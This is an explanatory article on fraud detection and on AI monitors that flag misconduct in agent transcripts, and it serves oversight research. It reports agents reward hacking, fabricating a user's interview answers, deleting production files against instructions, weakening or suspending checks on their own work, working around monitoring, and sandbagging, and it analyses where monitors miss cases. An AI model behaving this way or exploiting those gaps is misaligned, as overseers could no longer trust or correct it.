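# AI systems that flag deception and misconduct by other agents, and how they fail

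## What a flagging system does and how its errors are counted

A flagging system uses software and people to search records of what agents have done, mark the few cases that look like misconduct, and pass them to someone who can act. Banks use such systems to monitor card payments, and employers and governments use them to monitor what staff do on computer networks. Since about 2024, AI developers have also used them to monitor AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. All these systems follow the same steps, and people count their errors in the same way.

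*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a real card-fraud system works. One of its sample rules gives a fraud score of 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after a purchase on another continent. Suppose a card is used to buy shoes in Lyon and, forty minutes later, a laptop in São Paulo. An investigator phones the cardholder, and if the cardholder doesn't recognize the laptop payment, the investigator blocks the card and checks its other recent payments. By then the laptop payment has already gone through, because the system stops a payment immediately only when it triggers a blocking rule. Blocking rules have to be fast and very precise, or shops would turn away honest customers.

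The AI counterpart is a session used as a worked example in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper about training a small coding agent. The task was to resolve an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. Automatic rules marked the 64-step session as possible reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. An AI judge then reviewed the session. The researchers had told the judge that most of these candidates were false positives and that its job was to throw those out, but it confirmed this one as a hack.

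Similar cases are easy to find. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) began as a project to build training tasks for coding agents, where passing a hidden set of tests counts as solving the task. The researchers read transcripts to see how leading models attempted the tasks and found pervasive cheating they had not been looking for.

### From record to action

Flagging starts with a record. The record of a card payment contains only the shop, card, amount, date and time, so the bank's software adds history, such as the customer's average spending and the places where the card was last used. A detector can then pick up a payment that looks ordinary by itself but is odd for this customer. An AI agent leaves a much fuller record, the transcript, which holds what the agent saw, wrote and did during the task. Sometimes the transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes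 before it answers or acts.

A detector turns the record into a suspicion score. It can be a hand-written rule, a statistical model, an AI model that reads transcripts (a monitor), or a small classifier that researchers train on another model's internal activations (a probe). Bolton and Hand (2002) point out in *Statistical Fraud Detection* that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish that anyone committed fraud. A high score means that a case is unusual or resembles earlier frauds, so it should be investigated before the others.

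Somebody then has to set a threshold, and cases that score above it become flags. The number of investigators often determines the threshold, though ideally it would be set by weighing the harm of a missed fraud against the harm of a false alarm. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' model, software ranks the day's payments from most to least risky, and payment *x* becomes an alert if its rank *r*(*x*) ≤ *k*, where *k* is the number of alerts that investigators can check. (They concede that real systems raise alerts as payments arrive.) Whether a payment is flagged therefore depends partly on the other payments that day, so the same laptop purchase could be flagged on a quiet Tuesday but not in the week before Christmas.

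Review comes next, and AI monitors can flag far more transcripts than people can read. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, in which monitors read the transcripts of agents working inside the company, and human reviewers judge the flagged ones and decide how to respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's published figures. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them after automatic filtering. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and about one human reading for every 2,000 flags.

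The response to a flag tends to come after the misconduct. GovAI examines offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads the transcript once the agent has already acted. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's public documents that its monitors review a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end, and that staff should then dismiss the flag or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. The researchers expect many reviews to take much longer.

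The reviewer's conclusion becomes a label, "fraudulent" or "genuine", and engineers retrain the detector on these labels. Investigators supply only a small share of them. Cardholders supply more by disputing payments, which takes time. In the live system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this delay the blind period and says that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer once operational delays add up.

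The bank labels the vast majority of payments by default, recording them as genuine if nobody has complained after a month or so. Some of these payments are frauds that the detector missed and the cardholder overlooked, and they go into the training data as examples of honest spending.

Users don't get a regular record of what an AI agent did. They sometimes notice that something is wrong, but most transcripts would go unlabelled if developers waited for complaints, so researchers make labels themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) to measure how accurate monitors are. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks and concentrates on reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability on a test). According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic also construct synthetic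 transcripts that contain the kind of harmful act they worry about, then check whether the monitor flags them.

### Misconduct, and why deception is harder to label

Misconduct means breaking a rule that applies to the agent, so a reviewer needs the rule and a record of the act to label it. For example, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) counts a coding agent as cheating if it obtains the task's solution or expected outputs from an outside source instead of deriving them. The agent may look up knowledge it needs to work the problem out. If it tries to fetch the answer and fails, the judge has to look at what it did next before deciding. The judge can return "not applicable" when there is too little evidence. Applying this rule takes some care, but it doesn't require knowing what the agent was thinking.

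Misconduct is harder to identify when nobody wrote the rule down. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes reward hacking as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour, so whether something counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers intended. It is debatable whether an unstated intention is a rule that applies to the agent.

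Deception means causing someone to hold a belief that one takes to be false. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what the agent believed and, on most accounts, what it intended. Philosophers have long disagreed about these requirements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts that the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", includes honest mistakes, so some philosophers add intent, while others count omissions or don't require deceivers to disbelieve what they convey. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology that counts deliberate attempts whether or not they succeed. This suits a flagging system, which should also catch failed lies.

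Card fraud is also a kind of deception, and the dictionary that Bolton and Hand quote defines fraud as "criminal deception". But the bank doesn't need to know the thief's state of mind, because it can ask the cardholder a yes-or-no question about the payment. With an AI agent, investigators often have no such question to ask. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs are far less stable than a person's, because a change of context easily alters them and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model may also repeat a common misconception because its training made that sentence likely. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this is causally different from choosing a false statement for its misleading effect, though the output may be identical.

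For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce ran an AI judge over 8,600 real coding sessions. In one of them, it is hard to tell whether the agent deceived its user. The agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions and record the answers, but the question tool was broken and all sixteen questions came back empty. After each empty reply, the agent's reasoning text named a choice that the user had supposedly made. The agent then saved these decisions in a file for other agents to follow, and the user asked where the answers had come from. The agent's reasoning treated the answers as real, which is evidence against deception. But when challenged, the agent wrote that it had effectively been making the decisions up, and reasoning text may be a poor guide to what a model believes.

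Transluce's judge applies the test of whether a reasonable user would come away with a false impression when the agent had accurate information available. By that test, the invented interview is a severe case of overselling. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sampled sessions from the public dataset. It labels cases where the verdict could go either way separately, as a "tough call".

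Other researchers make similar compromises. *AI Deception* (2025) sets intentions aside and considers whether a system's signals lead someone to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also drop intent, but they label only statements that the model believes to be false. These compromises make labelling feasible, but a developer who learns that a model misled a user still doesn't know whether to correct a misconception or to worry that the model misleads people because it benefits from doing so.

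### Four outcomes and three rates

Once each case has a true answer, both flagging a case and not flagging it can be right or wrong. The table shows the four outcomes for an invented batch of 10,000 coding sessions, 100 of which involved cheating.

| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 (true positives) | 198 (false positives) | 278 |
| No flag | 20 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,722 |
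| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real misconduct that the system flags (80 / 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags (198 / 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 / 278, or about 29%). Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that involve misconduct (here 1%), and it falls as misconduct gets rarer. Accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly, is close to useless here because a system that never flagged anything would score 99%, while the system in the table scores 97.8%.

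In practice, reviewers who check every flag learn only the top row of the table, because the 20 missed cheats stay mixed in with thousands of honest sessions. A company can therefore know its precision exactly and have almost no idea of its recall. Suppose the reviewers have confirmed 80 of the 278 flags but don't know how many cheats the system missed. If it missed none, recall is 100% and the false positive rate is 2.0%. If it missed 500, recall falls to 14%, while the false positive rate rises only to 2.1%.

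A recall figure also depends on which part of the chain it describes. Say a monitor flags 80 of 100 synthetic test cases, an automatic filter passes on 60 of those, and human reviewers recognise 45 as serious. The company could truthfully report 80% recall for the monitor, but the whole chain caught 45%. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic test cases but not how often those cases pass the later filters and reach a person.

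All of these rates change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen guilty case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two cheating sessions score 90 and 40, and three honest ones score 50, 30 and 10. The detector ranks five of the six guilty-innocent pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

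A detector with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that denied having a certain hidden goal; one was telling the truth and the other was lying. The probe's AUROC was 0.995. At the threshold they had set, its recall was 94% and its false positive rate was 3%. At those rates, the probe would catch 94 of the cheats in the invented batch above, but it would also flag 297 honest sessions, so only 24% of its flags would be right. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues similarly object that AUROC measures the whole ranking, including the many low-ranked payments that no investigator will look at. They would rather count the frauds among the *k* alerts that investigators can check.

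### From hand-written rules to AI monitors

The oldest of these detectors are if-then rules that fraud investigators write by hand. They catch only tricks that an investigator has already seen, and different experts write different rules. Statistical scoring was later added alongside the rules, which remained in use. By the 1990s researchers were training neural networks on past card frauds, and HNC Software built Falcon, a fraud-detection package that relies heavily on such networks. Bolton and Hand cite a card database in which a conventional system had already cut the share of fraud from 0.2% to 0.1% before the neural network was applied. They also complain that researchers published little, because describing a detection method in detail helps the people it is meant to catch.

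Similarly, computer security officers at first read audit logs by hand, looking for signs such as failed attempts to log in as administrator. Programs that scanned the logs for known attack patterns soon replaced this manual review. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection. Many later systems drew on it, including some that learn each user's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when it changes.

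Intrusion detection had mostly targeted outsiders, including those using stolen accounts. Insider-threat programmes used the same tools to monitor people authorised to use the network. In October 2011, after the WikiLeaks disclosures, President Barack Obama ordered all US government agencies with classified networks to set up such programmes.

Research on using AI to monitor AI agents took shape around 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published experiments in which a weaker but trusted model scored a stronger model's code for signs of sabotage. Within two years, OpenAI and Anthropic were running monitors on their own internal agents. As far as GovAI is aware, they are still the only companies to have published anything about their offline monitoring. The field has also borrowed some vocabulary from work on insider threats. Pistillo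 and colleagues treat a misaligned AI agent, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a new kind of insider risk because it works inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

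## Detectors that read records of human conduct

Nearly every detector that banks and employers use on people is one of three types. Fixed rules look for a pattern that an expert has written down. Classifiers learn from past cases labelled as misconduct or innocent. Anomaly detectors need no labels, because they only measure how far a case is from normal behaviour. An organisation's labels mostly determine which type it can use and whether it can tell how well its detector works. Card issuers get plenty of labels, but they arrive late. Banks looking for money laundering get few they can trust, and employers looking for disloyal staff get almost none.

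### One payment, three detectors

In the earlier example, the laptop payment in São Paulo came forty minutes after the shoe purchase in Lyon. Suppose the laptop cost €1,200, the cardholder's average purchase is €60, the shop is new to them, and this is their seventh payment of the day. For comparison, suppose the same cardholder buys a €1,200 sofa a month later in Lyon, where they live, also from a new shop, as their second payment of the day.

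The rule about purchases on two continents within an hour gives the laptop a score of 0.95 and the sofa nothing. It is easy to explain to a customer or a regulator, and it works as soon as an investigator writes it. But investigators choose these scores by judgement, so the 0.95 isn't a measured probability. The rule also has a strict cutoff at sixty minutes, so the laptop would have scored nothing if the gap between purchases had been sixty-one minutes.

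A classifier weighs several clues together. One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, adds them up:

z = −8 + 0.15*a* + 3*c* + 1.5*n*

Here *a* is the price divided by the cardholder's average purchase, *c* is 1 if the previous purchase was on another continent, and *n* is 1 if the shop is new to the cardholder. (These weights are invented. In a real system, software picks the weights that best fit the labelled past payments.) A second formula turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

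p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the laptop, z = −8 + 3 + 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. The sofa differs only in *c*, so z is −3.5 and the score is 0.03. The change of continent multiplies the odds of fraud by e³, or about 20.

An anomaly detector measures only how unusual the payment is. Suppose this cardholder's purchases average €60, with a standard deviation of €95. The €1,200 laptop is then (1,200 − 60) / 95 = 12 standard deviations above average. If the cardholder makes two payments on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1, a seventh payment is 5 standard deviations above average. Combining the two gives a score of √(12² + 5²) = 13. The sofa, which cost the same but was bought on an ordinary day, scores 12.

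The classifier separates the two payments well because it has learned from past frauds that a change of continent matters more than a high price. The anomaly detector, which doesn't learn from past frauds, hardly separates them at all. Its advantage is that it could also detect a new kind of fraud, provided the fraud made the cardholder's spending look odd. It would miss any fraud that looked like ordinary shopping.

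Banks can use rules and a classifier together. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, both score the same payments, and a high score from either can raise an alert. Investigators write the rules, and can add one as soon as they see a new fraud tactic or delete one that causes too many false alarms. They can't edit the classifier by hand, so it changes only when engineers retrain it.

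### Card fraud

Card fraud is the easiest of these problems, because most victims eventually report it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used two batches of online payments by European cardholders, about 77 million payments in total. Fraud made up 0.19% of one batch and 0.24% of the other. Each payment had 51 features, which in systems like this include the number of payments the customer makes per day or in the same shop. Other researchers have added features from the network of cardholders and shops, since a shop linked to several defrauded cards is a clue.

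Models trained by ordinary methods tend to miss frauds this rare, because missing them all barely lowers accuracy. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and trained each of its 100 trees on all the frauds plus about as many randomly chosen genuine payments. This undersampling makes the scores far too high to read as probabilities, because about half the payments in each tree's training data are fraudulent. Investigators can still use the scores to rank payments, which is all they need to decide whom to phone first.

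Late labels do more damage because shoppers and thieves change their habits before the labels arrive. To measure this, the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after 15 days. They then used the payments from 2014 and 2015 to compare classifiers trained on different labels.

| Training data | Defrauded cards found per 100 checked |
|---|---|
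| Old labels, trained once and never updated | 23 |
| Labels at least 15 days old, retrained daily | 24 |
| Correct labels for every recent payment (impossible in practice) | 31 |
| Investigators' recent findings and older labels, as two classifiers with equal weight | 38 |

Daily retraining on stale labels was barely better than no retraining. Fresh labels for every payment, which are impossible to get in practice, added another seven cards per hundred. The best system had fewer fresh labels but did better still, because it gave extra weight to the risky-looking payments that investigators had checked, which resemble the ones it has to rank next.

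The choice of measure matters as much here as the choice of classifier. In a similar test with a seven-day delay, 77% of the payments flagged by the best system were frauds, but only 37% of the cards were defrauded, because thieves often use a stolen card several times. The impossible classifier had a higher AUROC (0.96 against 0.94) but found only 30 defrauded cards per hundred.

Newer classifiers still raise many false alarms on public data. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) tested several on IEEE-CIS, a public set of online payments. The best AUROC was 0.949, and the best precision was 30%, from a random forest with 72% recall and 93% accuracy. The random forest's figures imply that about 3.5% of the payments were fraudulent and that it flagged about 6% of the genuine ones. If only 0.24% of payments were fraudulent and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of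 the payments it flagged would be fraudulent.

Payment companies have far more data, but they publish little that outsiders can use. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model that outperformed the company's existing detector of abnormal behaviour by 111%. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the bank Revolut but reports only relative improvements, because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a doubling of recall means a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

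National totals better show what the whole defence achieves. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and lost £594.9 million. It stopped 69p of every pound attempted, up from 61p in 2016. Over the same period, losses fell from 0.084% of card spending to 0.057%. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158, but the number of cases rose to a record 3.78 million.

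Stronger customer authentication, such as one-time passcodes, deserves some of the credit. UK Finance attributes the lower loss per case to it, and the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) likewise finds authentication effective against the frauds it was designed to stop. The prevention figure comes from the banks themselves and is hard to check, because a refused payment never becomes a loss. If a bank refuses a genuine payment and counts it as prevented fraud, the mistake increases the figure.

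Nobody has an equally good count of the genuine payments refused. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments and Fraud Report*, 65% of merchants estimated that their false positive rate on online orders was between 2% and 10%. These are survey estimates, and a merchant may never learn that a customer it turned away was honest. American Banker cites a survey by the research firm Javelin in which 20% of consumers reported having a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous year. Most didn't seem to mind, and 70% thought the declines were necessary.

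Fraud is much harder to detect when a criminal tricks the customer into sending a bank transfer, which is called authorised push payment fraud. UK losses from it rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, almost as much as was lost to card fraud. Many of the usual clues are missing because the right person is using the right device. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, and that romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average. An anomaly detector can come to treat these early payments as normal. Phoning the customer may not help, because a victim who trusts the payee will probably confirm the payment. Some victims take years to realise what happened, so fraud labels arrive even later than they do for card payments.

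### Money laundering

Banks also have to look for customers who disguise the origin of criminal money. Their transaction-monitoring software usually applies rules to days or weeks of activity. A rule might flag a student's account that receives transfers from twenty strangers in a week and sends nearly all the money on within a day. That pattern suggests a money mule, someone who passes criminals' money through their own account. UK Finance's members disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025.

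An alert goes to an analyst, who compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. The analyst closes the alert if, for example, the student was collecting money for a group holiday. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, an investigator examines the account more closely, and the bank may file a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

A bank that reports suspected money laundering often never learns whether the suspicion was correct. A victim of card fraud notices missing money, but the people moving laundered money have no reason to complain. The bank can't check by phoning the customer, because the customer is the suspect and many countries forbid banks from revealing that they have filed a report. Police follow up only some reports, and a criminal case can take years. The bank also sees only its own part of a chain of transfers that may run through several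 other banks.

Banks therefore tend to train classifiers on their analysts' past decisions. Such a classifier learns to predict what the bank would report rather than what is criminal, and banks have reasons to report too much. It can still save work by ranking the least promising alerts last. But launderers whom no rule flagged are labeled legitimate in the training data, just as unreported card frauds are, so agreement with the analysts is weak evidence of what share of launderers the classifier catches. Anomaly detectors don't use these labels in training, but the bank still needs reliable labels to test whether they work.

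### Insider threats

Employers have even fewer confirmed cases to learn from. One solution is to add made-up cases to real records. In a 2013 project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the contractor SAIC and four universities worked with a real company's logs of staff computer use. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, reports about 5.5 million actions a day by roughly 5,500 people. An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, devised realistic cases of misuse and inserted them into the logs.

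The researchers turned the logs into more than 100 features and scored each user-day (one person's activity on one day). Some detectors looked for suspected misuse scenarios, while others looked for unusual statistical patterns, odd sequences of actions, or changes in the network of contacts between people and machines. Young, Goldberg and colleagues explain in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities* that expert knowledge helped to choose the features, so even the anomaly detectors depended on experts' ideas of what misuse looks like.

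Over two months of data, the best AUROC was 0.979. That is a strong result, but among 5,500 people, about 115 innocent employees would still score above the average culprit on a given day. The team also reported a lift of 65 among the 50 highest-scoring user-days, meaning planted misuse was 65 times as common there as in the data overall. If one user-day in a thousand contained misuse, about three of those 50 would be correct. That is far better than searching at random, but far too few to justify accusing anyone on the score alone.

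Figures for the best detector also slightly overstate what an employer could achieve, because the employer wouldn't know beforehand which detector would be best. The team later addressed this by combining detectors. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues ran such a combination over eight months of real logs and detected a large variety of scenarios that its developers had not anticipated. In a 16-month test, the combination came within five percent of the best individual detectors. This is good evidence that anomaly detection can find unfamiliar misuse, at least of the kinds that a red team thinks of.

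Planting cases of misuse in real logs keeps innocent but unusual behavior in the data, such as working at 3 a.m. before a deadline or taking over a colleague's job. But any real misuse already in the logs is labeled innocent, so flagging it counts as a false alarm.

Many researchers have no access to company logs, so they use artificial ones. The best-known dataset comes from CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, and simulates employees' log-ons, emails, web visits, and use of files and removable drives. A widely used version has 1,000 employees, of whom 70 are malicious insiders. Few real workforces have a share as high as 7%, so precision measured on this data will be much higher than most employers would get.

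The simulated innocent employees may be a bigger problem. They follow the designers' idea of normal behaviour and are probably more regular than real employees. Real logs contain gaps, shared accounts, the effects of reorganisations and strange behaviour with ordinary explanations. A detector can score well on artificial data by learning the difference between the program that generated ordinary work and the one that generated misuse. Artificial data is useful for checking that a detector runs and for comparing methods easily, but a high score on it is weak evidence that the detector would work in a real company.

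### Accounting fraud and leaked answers

Real cases can also mislead researchers if the training data reveals the test answers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues guarded against this by removing the card's identity number from the features. Otherwise the classifier could have learned that a particular card was used for fraud on Monday and been scored as detecting fraud on it again on Thursday, although a real bank would have blocked the card by then.

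A dispute over detecting accounting fraud centered on the same problem. In 2020 the *Journal of Accounting Research* published a machine-learning detector by Yang Bao and four colleagues, which used raw figures from the financial statements of US-listed companies. They reported, as their main finding, that it improved fraud detection by 70% over an earlier logistic regression. They also published their data and code, which allowed someone else to find the problem.

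Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the code and found that some fraudulent firms appeared in both the training data and the test data. Accounting frauds often last several years. If a company inflates its sales from 2001 to 2004 and the training data labels its 2002 accounts as fraudulent, the classifier can recognise the company's similar 2003 accounts without having learned anything about fraud in general. An auditor in 2003 would not have that label, because nobody would yet have exposed the company.

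The original researchers knew about this risk, so they relabelled the earlier years of such a fraud as honest in the training data to prevent the classifier from learning to recognise the firm as a fraudster. But this also teaches the classifier that some fraudulent accounts are honest. In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), Bao, Ke and colleagues re-examined their handling of these cases and defended their conclusions.

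Bao et al. later published an erratum. According to the erratum, as quoted in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report* (2023), the code had failed to relabel about 10% of the frauds that spanned the training and test periods, "which in turn helped model performance". In *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, Gow (2022) argues that the paper and erratum together are still likely to mislead readers about the key findings, and favours some form of retraction, perhaps followed by a corrected version. Machine learning may well beat the older method at finding accounting fraud, but the 70% figure is not a safe estimate of the improvement.

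## AI models that read the transcripts of other AI agents

A monitor reads the transcript, whereas a fraud classifier works on a few dozen numbers that engineers chose in advance. The monitor can therefore pick up misconduct that nobody thought to turn into a number. Developers can also tell it what to look for in plain English instead of training it on thousands of labelled cases, though they still need labelled transcripts to measure its accuracy. It can judge only what the transcript contains.

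### One transcript, from instruction to flag

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after its servers. An employee asks the agent to free up space on the test server by deleting logs more than 90 days old, and tells it to ask before touching the production server, which customers rely on. The transcript has five entries.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The employee's request, the rule about production and the company's standing instructions |
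| Tool call and result | The agent tries to connect to the test server and gets an error |
| Chain of thought | The agent reasons that production has the same log folder, and that clearing it would also free up space |
| Tool call and result | The agent deletes 1,212 log files from production |
| Final message | The agent tells the employee that it has removed the old logs |

The company's software puts this record into a prompt for the monitor, along with a question, such as whether the agent did anything its user had not authorised. The prompt also includes criteria for what does and doesn't count, and instructions to return a score from 0 to 10 with a reason, and sometimes a category and a severity. Here the monitor might return a score of 9, the category "unauthorised destructive action" and a high severity, because the agent deleted production files after the user told it to ask first.

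If the threshold is 7, this case is flagged. Its severity then determines whether someone gets an urgent alert or reads the case next week. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, describes a system that works this way. The system gives each issue a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest priority.

A monitor that read only the tool calls would see a routine clean-up, because the rule about production is in the instructions. A monitor that read only the final message would see a true statement that leaves out which server the agent cleaned. Without the chain of thought, a monitor could still catch the deletion, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored the rule or mixed up the two servers. If a manager had approved the deletion by phone, the flag would be a false alarm, but the transcript wouldn't show that.

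### OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of the coding traffic from agents inside the company. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the chain of thought. The system sent more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

Over five months, OpenAI found agents working around restrictions and monitoring, trying to upload files to the public internet, and trying to manipulate users with planted instructions. It found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to finish their assigned tasks, and saw no sign that they had goals beyond them.

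Motives are harder to read from a transcript than actions. In one case, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began replying with orders to delete files, written as though the user had to obey them. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Some readers of the announcement thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop, although deleting those files probably wouldn't have done that.

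The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, and others that they hadn't. This is good evidence that it catches the kind of misconduct a busy engineer notices, but much weaker evidence about its recall, the share of all misconduct that it catches. Suppose agents misbehaved in 1,000 sessions, employees reported 40 of them, and the monitor flagged those 40 and 160 others. The monitor would have caught everything the employees reported, but its recall would be 20%. Employees are most likely to notice misconduct with conspicuous effects, such as a missing file, and those cases are likely to be easy for a monitor to catch too.

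A model may also be lenient toward copies of itself. OpenAI's monitoring staff said they run several monitors, including older models, on each transcript but still prefer to rely mainly on the strongest ones.

OpenAI had stricter rules by the time it released GPT-6 Astra. It required monitoring of all internal work in which Astra models used tools, with alerts to people who could stop the work, and paused any work that didn't comply.

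### Customers' agents

OpenAI also began monitoring Astra agents that work for its customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all tool-using work in the model's external deployment and uses significant computing power. The system checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when a mistake could be serious, such as when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

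The details depend on which API (programming interface) connects the customer's software to the model. The table is based on OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*.

| Connection | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop the agent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, using one of three features that carry a conversation's context from one request to the next | Yes | Yes |
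| Responses API, using none of these features | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

OpenAI receives an agent's work as a series of separate requests. To stop the agent, the system has to recognise the next request as part of the same conversation, and the three features make this possible.

OpenAI's accounts of the coverage don't quite match. Its help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, mentions monitoring only for the kind of request in the first row. Both that page and the developer guide exclude Chat Completions, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement about all tool-using work unless Astra agents can't use tools through that API.

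Even where OpenAI can stop an agent, it may do so too late, because the monitor reads the transcript while the agent keeps working. In the log example, if the monitor flagged the deletion a minute after it happened, stopping the agent would protect the next folder but wouldn't restore the 1,212 files. OpenAI also warns that an alert showing the system registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. It advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. A monitor that checked every action beforehand could have prevented the deletion, but the agent would have had to wait for each check.

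Customers do much of the review. When OpenAI pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user can read the findings, compare them with what the agent did, and in some cases let the agent continue. The user can't resume a chat that OpenAI has ended. OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation to customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, so they have to go through the agent's work themselves to find out what might be wrong.

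OpenAI says a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed. But its instructions for customers don't include a false positive rate, so customers can't tell whether most stopped tasks were dangerous or harmless.

### Rates of misconduct in real coding sessions

Transluce used a similar method to measure how often agents misbehaved in 8,600 real coding sessions. It looked for overselling and for agents weakening the checks on their own work without permission. The AI judge found severe cases of the second behavior in 1.9% of sessions from the public dataset. In one case, an agent suspended a mandatory review so that its own code could go live.

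The judge followed a written procedure. First it had to find a check that applied to the agent's work, such as a test suite or a required review. Then it had to decide whether the agent had weakened the check, and whether the user had knowingly allowed that. An instruction to "skip the tests" counted as permission, but "just get it done" did not. The agent's own opinion that the check was irrelevant did not count.

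An AI model drafted the procedure from a short description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote parts of it by hand. They tried it on 100 random sessions, read the cases that the judge rated severe, and revised it several times. They then had a second model argue against each severe verdict, and used the disagreements to revise the procedure again.

These steps were mainly meant to reduce false positives among the severe cases. The judge also had to treat a case as not severe whenever the evidence was unclear. The rates of severe cases are therefore probably too low, but measuring by how much would require a full set of human labels. Omissions were especially hard to catch because the judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required review, while a false statement may be visible in a single line.

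The 1.9% figure is a share of all sessions, but many coding sessions involve no tests or reviews for the agent to evade. If only a quarter of the sessions had such a check, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%. One user, who may have given agents unusually explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases. People also gave different models different work, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

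Agents were often frank about their reasoning in these transcripts. They called it "pragmatic" to skip a check on a small change, or claimed that a failing test had nothing to do with their work. They seldom verified such claims. Most of these cases stayed ambiguous because the transcript didn't contain enough of the code to show whether the agent was right.

### Accuracy on labelled transcripts

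Researchers can measure a monitor's recall on METR's MALT dataset, which contains 10,919 labelled transcripts. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, confirming 1,014 as harmless and finding behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. It therefore tested monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

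The agents produced the 103 examples of reward hacking without being told to cheat. METR found the examples by looking for suspiciously good scores, searching for words such as "exploit", and using AI classification, then checked each one by hand. This selection method probably makes the test somewhat easier than real monitoring, because a subtle hack with an ordinary score and no telltale words was less likely to get into the dataset.

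METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe examples, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have revealed that the sandbagging was prompted, so METR had another model edit the text. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

The monitors then scored each transcript from 0 to 10.

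| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Best monitor's AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
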